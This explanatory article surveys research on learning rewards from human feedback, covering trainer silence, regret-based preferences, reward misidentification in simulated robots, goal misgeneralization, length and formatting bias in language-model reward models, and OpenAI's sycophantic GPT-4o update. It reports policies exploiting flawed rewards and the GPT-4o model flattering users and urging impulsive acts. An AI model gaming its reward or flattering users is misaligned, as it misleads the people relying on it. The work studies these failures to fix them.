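For example, a trainer with μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 usually rewards correct acts but seldom punishes wrong ones. This trainer stays silent after 18% of correct acts and 82% of wrong ones. If the learner initially gives an act a 50% chance of being correct, one silence lowers that to 18% and two lower it to about 5%. If μ₊ and μ₋ were swapped, so that the trainer mostly punished, one silence would raise the chance to 82%. If μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, the learner can infer nothing from silence.

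Programmers seldom know a trainer's habits in advance, so I-SABL, an extension of SABL, infers them during training. In situations where explicit feedback has already shown which actions are correct, the learner can check how often the trainer stays silent after correct and wrong actions. In experiments where people trained an on-screen animal to chase away approaching objects, SABL and I-SABL needed less feedback than methods that treated responses as numerical rewards.

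Trainers' habits varied enough to make this worthwhile. Volunteers, some from online dog-training groups, relied mainly on reward in 125 training sessions, regularly used both reward and punishment in 93, and relied mainly on punishment in only six. Paid online workers training a virtual dog used both in 151 sessions and relied mainly on reward in only 25. The groups differed in recruitment, pay and other respects, so the cause is unclear, but a method that assumed the volunteers' habits would often have misinterpreted the workers' feedback.

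Cederborg and colleagues asked 26 people to judge recorded moves in the video game Pac-Man. On average, they said nothing about 30% of the moves. A learner that treated silence as approval did better than one that ignored it or treated it as disapproval. This was true even when the researchers had told people that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better.

The result may be due more to the game than to the teachers. The recorded play was much better than random, and labelling every recorded move as good also produced better learning than labelling every move as bad. Telling people that silence would count as approval made their feedback less useful. On one of the two boards, the learner's average score was 413 when people had no instructions about silence and 371 when they were told it would count as approval.

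SABL doesn't handle feedback that depends on past behaviour. It assumes that praise always means a correct act, so if a trainer praises the alright route because the dog used to do worse, SABL becomes more confident that the alright route is the goal. It also keeps separate estimates for each situation, so it can't transfer what it learns about the rug from one room to another. COACH allows for changing standards but ignores silence. To handle both changing standards and silence, a learner would need to estimate the trainer's habits and what the trainer currently expects of it.

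### Preferences that reflect regret

The standard people judge by also matters when they compare two clips of behaviour instead of rating single acts. Christiano and colleagues' method assumes that people prefer the clip with more total reward. In 2022, W. Bradley Knox, one of TAMER's inventors, and colleagues proposed that people prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one whose choices came closer to the best available.

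In the garden with nine tiles, suppose every step costs 1 point and entering the house earns 10. In one clip, a dog takes three correct steps from the start and stops next to the house. In the other, a dog starts next to the house and walks the same three steps in reverse. Both clips total −3 points, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will choose each one half the time. The first dog made no mistakes, so its regret is 0. The second dog wasted three steps and needs three more to get back, so its regret is 6. With regret in the formula, it predicts that people will choose the first clip 99.8% of the time.

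A clip's regret is the negative sum of its actions' advantages, measured against the best possible policy rather than the learner's current one. A person who judges by regret therefore keeps the same standard as the learner improves. Regret could explain why people prefer the first clip, but not why they praised the alright step only after seeing a dog behave badly.

If people judge by regret but developers fit a model of summed reward, the model learns something close to these advantages, which the developers mistake for rewards. Knox and colleagues argued in 2023 that this does little harm if developers avoid one pitfall, a constant error in the scores. The best action in any situation should score exactly 0, but comparisons between clips of equal length reveal only differences, so every step's score may be too high by the same amount. Each correct step then adds to the total, and a learner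 that maximises the total can gain by putting off entering the house.

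## Simulated robots that learned rewards from preferences

Reward misidentification occurs when a learned reward predicts judgements well but trains the policy toward the wrong behaviour. It is hard to prove with human judges because people can't write down the exact reward they had in mind. Instead of asking people, Tien and colleagues used simulated robot tasks that already had a reward function. They computed every preference from that function, which they hid from the learner.

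In Reacher, an arm with two joints must move its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot carries food on a spoon to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a patient's arm. For each task, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward, then recorded it with random actions mixed in at six levels, from none to all. The 324 recordings in the largest data set form 52,326 pairs, and the preferred recording in each pair was the one with more true reward. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula to train a small network to learn a reward from these pairs, then trained a new policy on this reward for a million steps.

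Because the researchers knew the true reward, they could run three checks. They tested the learned reward on pairs from 60 fresh recordings, to check that the network had not failed to learn. They measured how well the new policy did the real task. Finally, they used the learned reward to score both the new policy and a policy trained on the true reward. In all three tasks the policy trained on the true reward scored lower, so the learned reward was wrong. If it had scored higher, the learned reward might have been sound and the new policy's training at fault.

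| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs predicted correctly | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Success rate, policy trained on true reward | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Learned reward's score for the first policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward's score for the second policy | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

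### Why the arm spun and the spoon went behind the head

The true reward in Reacher depends only on the fingertip's distance from the target and on how hard the motors work. The policy trained on the learned reward folded the arm and spun it as fast as it could. In the recordings, high speed was correlated with slightly higher reward, and the network had learned a small positive weight on speed.

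A small weight is enough to cause this. Suppose the score is closeness to the target, from 0 to 1, plus 0.1 times the arm's speed, and speeds in the recordings differ by at most 1. Differences in speed then change the score by at most 0.1, so they rarely affect which recording scores higher. But a policy can make some features far larger than they were in the training data. If it spins the arm at a speed of 50, it gets 5 points from speed, five times as much as it could get by touching the target.

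In Feeding, the learner used a relevant quantity but learned the wrong relationship between it and the reward. Let x be the spoon's position relative to the mouth, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. The true reward for distance is −|x|, which is highest at the mouth. In most recordings the spoon approached from the front, where −|x| equals x, and the network learned a reward that rises with x. At x = 3, behind the head, the true reward is −3 but the learned reward is 3. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

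The learned reward for Itch Scratching contained the same confusion of signed and absolute distance. It also gave too much weight to the movements of two of the robot's joints, so the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

Each policy moved into situations where a correlation from the recordings no longer held. The held-out recordings contained the same correlations, so accuracy on them did not reveal the problem. Higher accuracy also did not reliably indicate a better reward model. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy that had trained on less data.

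### Conditions that made the error better or worse

In Reacher, the network received joint angles, joint speeds and the target's coordinates, none of which affect the true reward. Performance improved drastically when Tien and colleagues removed these distractors, and the more they left in, the worse it was. Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, where the main error involved an input that does affect the true reward.

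Imperfect judges led to worse policies, usually without lowering test accuracy much. The researchers simulated judges who chose at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula, who gave more weight to the end of a recording, who skipped pairs in which both recordings were poor, or who gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. The random judge and the skipping judge both produced test accuracy at least as high as a perfect judge did, but far worse policies. The skipping judge makes no mistakes, but gives no evidence about which of two bad behaviours is worse. More data from the random judge seemed to hurt, although the share of wrong labels stayed just under 3%.

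Tien and colleagues' comparison of reward functions shows why the noise was hard to notice. They used EPIC, a distance that is 0 when two reward functions are equivalent. On the Feeding recordings, the reward learned from the random judge was closer to the true reward than the one learned from the perfect judge (0.136 against 0.165). In the situations that policies reached during training, the reward learned from the random judge was further away (0.164 against 0.130).

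Hiding relevant information did the most damage. When the Feeding reward model could not detect what happened to the food, success fell from 0.97 to 0.04. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy with the same restricted view succeeded 99% of the time if it trained on the true reward, so only the reward model needed to know about the food. (The fully informed model did much better here than the 0.60 in the table, so the settings evidently differed.)

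More data helped substantially in only one of the three tasks, Feeding, where success rose from 0.06 to 0.44 and then 0.60 as the number of pairs rose from 780 to 7,140 and then 52,326. In Reacher, success rose only from 0.04 to 0.10, and in Itch Scratching it never exceeded 0.013. Larger networks brought steady gains only in Feeding with the largest data set, and they did worse than small networks on the smallest data sets.

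HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, was an exception. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was directly available to the reward model. With 780 pairs, the learned reward was wrong in the usual way. With 52,326, it correctly scored the policy trained on the true reward higher than the policy trained on the learned reward, at 816 points to 191. The second policy succeeded only 33% of the time, against 86% for the first, but the problem was in the second policy's training. Without the third check, this would have looked like another case of reward misidentification.

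### Better inputs and penalties for straying

In Itch Scratching, contact counts as a scratch only if the tool has moved far enough since its last contact and isn't pressing too hard. The network received all the information needed to work this out, but it failed even with more data, a larger network, perfect labels and no distractors. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input indicating whether a scratch had occurred. This repair is useful but requires a designer who already knows what counts as a scratch, and people use preference learning partly because such things are hard to specify.

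Another approach is to keep the policy near the behaviour in the recordings, much as the KL penalty does in RLHF. Tien and colleagues trained a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the recordings from the behaviour of a trained policy. They used its output to estimate how far a policy had strayed from the recordings, and subtracted that estimate from the reward. They tried four penalty strengths, from 0.01 to 10, and performance got worse. Like the reward, the discriminator was learned and had errors, and it stayed fixed while the policy trained, so the policy could find strange behaviour that the discriminator misclassified as similar to the recordings.

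Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, made a similar penalty work by retraining the discriminator alongside the policy. They assume that the available reward, the proxy, has a correlation r with the true reward in the situations that some sensible base policy visits. If gains over the base policy are in standard deviations, then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) χ²))

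where χ² grows as the new policy spends more time in situations that the base policy rarely reaches. Suppose r is 0.8. If a policy gains 1.5 on the proxy with a χ² of 4, its true gain is at least (1.5 − 1.2) / 0.8, or about 0.4. If it gains 2 by straying until χ² is 25, the bound is (2 − 3) / 0.8, or −1.25, and the true reward may have fallen.

In one test, a policy gave insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and the proxy reward put saving money on insulin ahead of the patients' health. The base policy had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands). Maximising the proxy without a penalty lowered this to −599. The usual RLHF penalty, which compares the actions chosen by the trained and base policies, gave −73.4. A penalty that compares the situations the two policies reach gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 of a policy trained on the true reward. Slightly smaller doses look harmless one at a time,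 but together they push glucose far outside the healthy range, so a penalty has to account for where the actions lead. For a language model that writes a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent, and using χ² instead of KL brought only a small improvement.

These results don't show that retraining the discriminator would have made Tien and colleagues' penalty work. Their recordings included purely random behaviour, so staying close to them was a weaker safeguard than staying close to a sensible policy.

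### Asking about the policy's own behaviour

If optimisation leads the policy into new situations, the obvious remedy is to ask the judge about its behaviour there. Christiano and colleagues tested whether this matters by collecting all their comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. In the video game Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence.

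*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reports a more direct test in nine games. The researchers froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. This did not clearly beat training the agent and the reward model together in any game. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agents found behaviour that raised the predicted reward while the actual score collapsed. When feedback continued during training, the judge could mark such behaviour down as soon as it became common, and agents did not persistently exploit the reward model.

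Tien and colleagues could not reproduce this success in a preliminary test. After each round of training, they took ten recordings of the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the original recordings, and updated both the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model's test error was very low, but the policy still performed poorly. This is surprising because a recording of bad behaviour that the reward model scores highly should produce a large prediction error and a large correction. Perhaps each correction removed one loophole and the policy then learned to exploit another, which is easier when the reward model has dozens of inputs.

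The choice of questions matters as well as their timing. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most, but in some tasks this worked less well than choosing pairs at random. This method is poor at detecting a spurious feature that every model has learned, because the models will then make the same wrong prediction.

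Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, studied the case where the learner can ask for more comparisons but cannot record new behaviour. They built six small grid worlds and deliberately gave them spurious features. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when the agent stands still. If the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, the water is calm when it succeeds, so a reward model may learn to reward calm water, which the agent can produce by stopping anywhere.

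IMPEC (information-guided preference chain) ranks recordings. It selects the recording whose place in the ranking would most reduce the reward model's uncertainty, then finds that place by asking the judge to compare it with recordings already ranked. If the judge prefers A to B and B to C, the learner records a preference for A over C without asking, so a chain of 30 recordings can supply up to 435 pairs.

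In a task where the agent had to cross a gap in a row of lava, IMPEC's average return was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for ordinary preference learning with the same 300 questions. In a larger set of runs, 2 of 25 failed with IMPEC and 6 of 25 with the ordinary method. Choosing informative pairs without building a ranking also failed 6 times, so the ranking seems to matter. But the evidence is weak. The difference in failures has a p-value of 0.08, only one of the six tasks gave a p-value below 0.05, and every method did badly in a task where the agent had to find the right door. Chen and colleagues also kept the judge's errors rare. With a less reliable judge, one wrong answer could misplace a recording and corrupt every pair derived from its position.

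Ordinary preference learning became as consistent as IMPEC when Chen and colleagues gave it 1,500 questions, five times as many. More data can help here because calm water and reward don't go together in some of the recordings. More data does little without such recordings. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) found this with a simulated robot arm in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. The arm had to pick up the larger of two cubes, and in training the larger cube was always red. Increasing the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task barely improved the ordinary methods when the colours were reversed.

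Each preference therefore comes with a reason, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space where the reward model represents recordings. Training splits each representation into a part along that direction and a remainder. The first part has to account for the preference, while the remainder has to contribute equally to the scores of both recordings.

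With camera images as input, an ordinary reward model predicted 83% of preferences about picking up a cube when the colours matched training and 17% when they were swapped. Training it on four tasks together, two of which had a blue larger cube, raised accuracy on the swapped colours to 53%. This partly achieved the effect of the balanced pairs in the earlier example of accuracy and length. Adding reasons for the preferences raised accuracy to 96%. The benefit was smaller when the model received object positions instead of images, and in one of the four tasks the ordinary model did better. In a test with two tasks, giving reasons for only a quarter of the pairs preserved most of the improvement. However, a program supplied all the reasons, and they were always true, whereas people may give the wrong reason for a choice, or none. *GIFT* (2026) describes a related method that bases a robot's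 reward on the person's high-level intent so that it doesn't depend on correlations in the training setting.

### When the reward is right and the policy still goes wrong

A policy can learn to depend on the wrong feature even if its reward contains no error. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this in CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles and enemies to collect a coin. The coin gives 10 points and is the only source of points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

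The agent's policy and its critic had learned to rely on different features. The critic's reward predictions peaked just before the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. But when Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through that wall, it kept running right in all 114 cases.

The CoinRun agent's fault differs from the spinning arm's because the agent was trained on the true reward and scores badly on it when the coin is moved. Further training with the coin in new places can therefore correct the agent. The spinning arm already scores extremely well on its learned reward, so further training on that reward reinforces the spinning.

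The agent went for the coin much more reliably when just 2% of training levels had the coin in a random place. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

Such small amounts aren't always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in one corner of a maze. The mouse kept going to the corner unless at least about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In a second maze game, 1% was enough. If 1% of mazes expose the mistake and a policy can earn at most 1 point per maze, a policy with the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 points per maze on average, so training that stops slightly short of the optimum may never correct the goal.

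Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead chose levels by regret, the difference between the best possible score and the agent's own. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret only when the cheese is outside the corner, so the method chooses those mazes more often. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, every version of the method worked when 1% of the mazes were of this kind. But the program has to estimate the best possible score, and in a harder game with keys and chests, a poor estimate made one version do worse than choosing levels at random.

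A person can also identify the right reward by answering one well-chosen question. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that works out two rewards consistent with its training, one for the coin and one for the end of the level, and shows a person an image for each. One choice between the images is enough because each reward favors a different image, whereas 52,326 comparisons failed to identify the right reward for Reacher.

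Choosing levels by regret does not involve consulting a person, and it requires a reward that is still correct in unusual levels. Applied to Reacher with the learned reward, this method would not have identified a fast-spinning arm as a failure, because that arm scored higher on the learned reward than one that reached the target.

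## Response length in language-model reward models

Language models usually write longer answers after RLHF than before it. Researchers noticed this early but mostly dismissed it as a side effect of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common algorithm for training the language model to earn higher scores from the reward model. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the effect and traced most of it to the reward model.

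They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preference pairs, which differed in where the labels came from:

- WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons of long answers to general questions, with labels from human judges.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical question site Stack Exchange. The answer with more upvotes counts as the preferred one.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of conversational replies. A language model wrote both replies, one after a request to be helpful and the other after a request to be unhelpful, so no person judged them.

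| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens per answer before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens per answer after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains at matched length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

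The labels favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward models' scores correlated strongly with length among eight answers to the same prompt. On WebGPT, the reward model was only about six percentage points more accurate than a rule that always picks the longer answer.

Singhal and colleagues calculated the last row by sorting answers into 20-token bins by length and comparing the average reward in each bin before and after RLHF. If a model only shifts from short answers to long ones, its average reward rises but the reward within each bin stays the same. This shift accounts for almost all of the gain on WebGPT. Few WebGPT or Stack answers from before training were similar in length to those from after it, so they repeated the test with a stronger KL penalty, which gave shares of 15%, 57% and 19%. Stack may differ because its answers were already close to the length limit.

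Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that considers only length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

With a target of 156 tokens on WebGPT, the length-only reward gives a 78-token answer a score of 0.5, regardless of content. AI judges, standing in for people, compared the trained policies with the starting models. Policies trained with the length-only reward won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained with the real reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%, respectively.

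The judges may have favoured length, but that can't fully explain the results. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting WebGPT model gave longer answers than the length-only policy (141 tokens against 118), yet won only 48% of comparisons. Without the KL penalty, the length-only policy won 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the model has to add length through description. If so, the experiment shows that the reward models contributed little, but not that the judges cared only about length.

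### The pairs a reward model learns

Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five passes through the data to see where the preference for length came from. For each pair of answers, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's score and averaged this gap over every pass except the first. The gap was near zero for most pairs, so the model had learned little about them. In pairs with a large positive gap, the preferred answer was usually the longer one. A large negative gap meant the model was confidently wrong, and people had preferred the shorter answer in the overwhelming majority of these pairs.

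This resembles overshadowing, with length as the salient cue, but only part of the evidence fits. A salient cue overshadows others by shrinking the prediction error. Here most pairs had a score gap near zero, so their error was nearly as large as at the start of training, yet the model learned nothing else from them. The averages also leave out the first pass, so we can't tell from them whether the model learned about length before other features.

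For a better test, Singhal and colleagues removed length as a cue by discarding pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one at every size of length difference. If length had been overshadowing other features, a model trained on the remaining pairs should learn them. On Stack, the model did so to some extent, reaching 61.9% accuracy with almost no correlation between length and reward (−0.09). On WebGPT, accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, which suggests that reward models had relied on length because they could find little else in the data that predicted the labels. Singhal and colleagues favour this explanation, and attribute strong length bias to reward models' inability to learn clear features from most pairs.

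### Seven attempts to keep answers short

Singhal and colleagues tried seven changes to the data, the reward model and policy training. The table gives the average length of the outputs in tokens, then how often AI judges preferred them to outputs from standard RLHF. A dash marks a run without a usable result, usually because the reward did not rise during training.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
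|---|---|---|---|
| No RLHF (starting model) | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Standard RLHF | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Data: balance the pairs by length | – | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Data: add pairs that include an answer to the wrong question | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Reward model: train only on low-confidence pairs | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |
| Policy: triple the KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
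| Policy: leave out long answers | 127, 48% | – | – |
| Policy: penalise length in the reward | – | – | 72, 44% |
| Policy: rescale rewards to steady the training | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |

No change worked in every setting. Every change to the policy's training left answers longer than the starting model's, and the judges rated none of them better than standard RLHF. Changes to the data were more promising. Balancing the Stack pairs made answers shorter than the starting model's, and the judges preferred them to those from standard RLHF.

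Adding pairs that include an answer to a different question was the only change that weakened the correlation with length in all three settings without reducing the reward model's accuracy. In these pairs, even an answer that people rejected is labeled better than an answer to a different question. Relevance therefore predicts the label in every added pair, while length probably predicts it in few of them.

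Balancing the lengths reduced the RLCD reward model's correlation with length only from 0.67 to 0.62. Perhaps the model had learned to reward features that tend to make answers longer, such as the number of details, and balancing does not remove those features.

PPO does not lengthen answers by itself. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness, for which a short refusal is often the best reply. The model's scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO did not make the answers longer.

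### Later corrections and their side effects

Length inflation has persisted in newer models. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that standard training doubled Qwen3-8B's average answer on a set of hard prompts from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a rescaled reward, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the model's score on those prompts rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so the improvement evidently did not require longer answers. Length bias in reward models is harder to correct. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), a standard reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.533, and the best method tested reduced the correlation only to 0.468.

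Some developers have overcorrected for reward models' preference for length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model that judges correctness should prefer both correct versions to the wrong answer equally often. The oldest model could hardly tell right from wrong at normal length but often chose the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one.

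Fein and colleagues reduced both faults by finding the direction in the network's internal state that separates padded answers from concise ones and removing it before the network computes its score. When they used the modified reward models to pick the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

A length penalty can also replace one problem with another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with and without such a penalty. With the strongest penalty, answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. RLHF without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the drop in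 trivia accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues point out that penalising length discourages hedging, which reward models already tend to score lower. Accuracy could have fallen simply because short answers leave less room for reasoning.

They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a real repair from one that moves the bias to another feature, even if the tester knows the true reward. The same corrected reward model can have either effect, depending on which policy developers train with it. Testers therefore have to examine what the trained policy writes and measure several features besides the one they corrected. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough evidence to show that a bias was removed and not just moved.

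A correlation calculated across all prompts together can hide a length bias among answers to the same prompt. One published length correction reduced the average correlation between length and reward across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But a policy learns from comparisons among answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the correction made the four most recent reward models favour shorter answers. In three of them, this correlation was stronger than it had been before the correction.

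### Bold text and lists

Formatting is even easier to change than length. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed every pair containing bold text or lists from a preference data set. They then added a few pairs in which the two answers differed only in format and the formatted one was preferred. They trained reward models on this data and tested them on new pairs that also differed only in format.

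With no added pairs, the reward model preferred the version with a list 51% of the time. This rose to 71.5% when list pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. For bold text, adding pairs at 0.7% raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%. So few pairs can have such a large effect because the two answers in each pair differ only in format, so only format can explain the preference, and the rest of the data contained no counterexamples.

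Zhang and colleagues then tested how much a policy would exploit a reward model with preferences for bold text and lists. The simplest method, best-of-n selection, involves no training. A language model writes n answers, and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As n rose to 256, the share of selected answers with bold text grew from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists grew from 57.1% to 64.4%.

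Training had a larger effect. Zhang and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the policy learns from preference pairs without using a reward score directly. To make each pair, the reward model chose the best and worst of five answers the policy had written to a prompt. They did this either once, with 60,000 prompts (offline), or in three rounds of 20,000, with new answers from the latest policy each time (online).

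| | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Online DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

The first online round produced about as much bias as all of offline training. Later rounds added more because each started from a policy that already used the formats more often. If 0.4% of answers contain bold text, about 2% of prompts will yield at least one bold answer in five attempts, so the reward model seldom has one to choose. If 4.2% of answers contain bold text, about 19% of prompts will yield one, which gives the next round many more pairs in which the reward model can prefer the bold answer.

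Deleting every pair with bold text or lists removed 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate, and some preference for bold text remained. Zhang and colleagues had more success training two scores that together predicted which response was preferred, one correlated with the format and one not. This reduced the preference for bold text from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little or no loss of accuracy.

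### Which model wrote the answer

Preference data can also contain cues that come from how researchers collected it. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for them by training 25 reward models on overlapping parts of the same data, so that 20 models trained on each pair of responses and five did not. They measured a pair's memorisation as the average probability that the 20 models gave to the person's actual choice, minus the average for the other five. If those averages are 0.9 and 0.4, the pair's memorisation is 0.5.

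In the PRISM data set, about 1,400 people rated answers from 21 language models. The reward models never received the names of these models, but they gave higher scores to answers in the style of particular ones. People mostly preferred those models too, so style was a useful clue. When someone had preferred an answer from a lower-scoring model, however, the reward models tended to get the pair wrong unless they had trained on it. They treated length the same way, scoring longer answers higher in new pairs and memorising the pairs in which a shorter answer had won.

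When the shorter answer in a pair is preferred, that is evidence that something other than length matters. A reward model that memorises the pair fits the label without learning what that something is. A policy can then get a high score by imitating the length and style of a popular model's answers.

In a second data set, a single language model wrote all the answers, so authorship could not serve as a cue. Memorisation was high for people with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues regard this as another artefact of data collection, but these people may instead have had different preferences.

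The study found associations rather than causes, and its main reward models had only 1 billion parameters. A smaller check at 3 billion parameters gave similar results. Fein and colleagues found a related effect in larger models. All five of their reward models gave somewhat higher or lower scores to text typical of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

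### Whether people want longer answers

People may really prefer longer answers, in which case a reward model that favours length has learned their preference correctly. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application whose users choose between answers from two unnamed models. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, found that length was the dominant style factor in votes on Chatbot Arena, a similar public site.

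Such figures don't show that people like length for its own sake, because a better answer may also need more words. One way to separate the two is to add length to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A wins) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ × length difference)

Fitting γ to the votes estimates how each model would do if all answers were equally long. When Li and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. In Scale AI's ranking, adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applies the same idea to a benchmark with an AI judge. But the adjustment can remove too much. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better, and the formula then counts some of the improvement as an effect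 of length.

Editing an answer avoids this problem because the content stays the same. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers to make them wordier, or to add lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the preferences of four reward models.

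The reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of these pairs, so people liked lists too. The reward models preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time, but disagreed with people considerably more often in those pairs. Across all five features, having more of the feature correlated on average at 0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices. These reward models therefore favoured padding more than people did. The experiment provides little evidence about answers that are longer because they contain more information, which people may well prefer.

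Even a real preference for length can conflict with what people want from an answer. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities considerably improved AI judges' evaluations, especially on facts, but did not significantly improve crowd workers' evaluations.

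## The GPT-4o update and what human approval tracks

People may also approve an answer because it agrees with them. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users when it should have corrected or cautioned them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

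OpenAI trains these updates on several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Memory had also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

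Adding a new reward signal can reduce the influence of an old one, even if the old one doesn't change. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest correction 1 point above a flattering answer, and the signal from users' clicks scores the flattering answer 2 points above the correction. If clicks have 10% of the total weight, the correction leads by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points. If they have 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, and training favours flattery. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI doesn't say how much each change contributed.

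### Why the tests missed it

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and none of the tests required for a release measured it. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts, which it later called the wrong decision.

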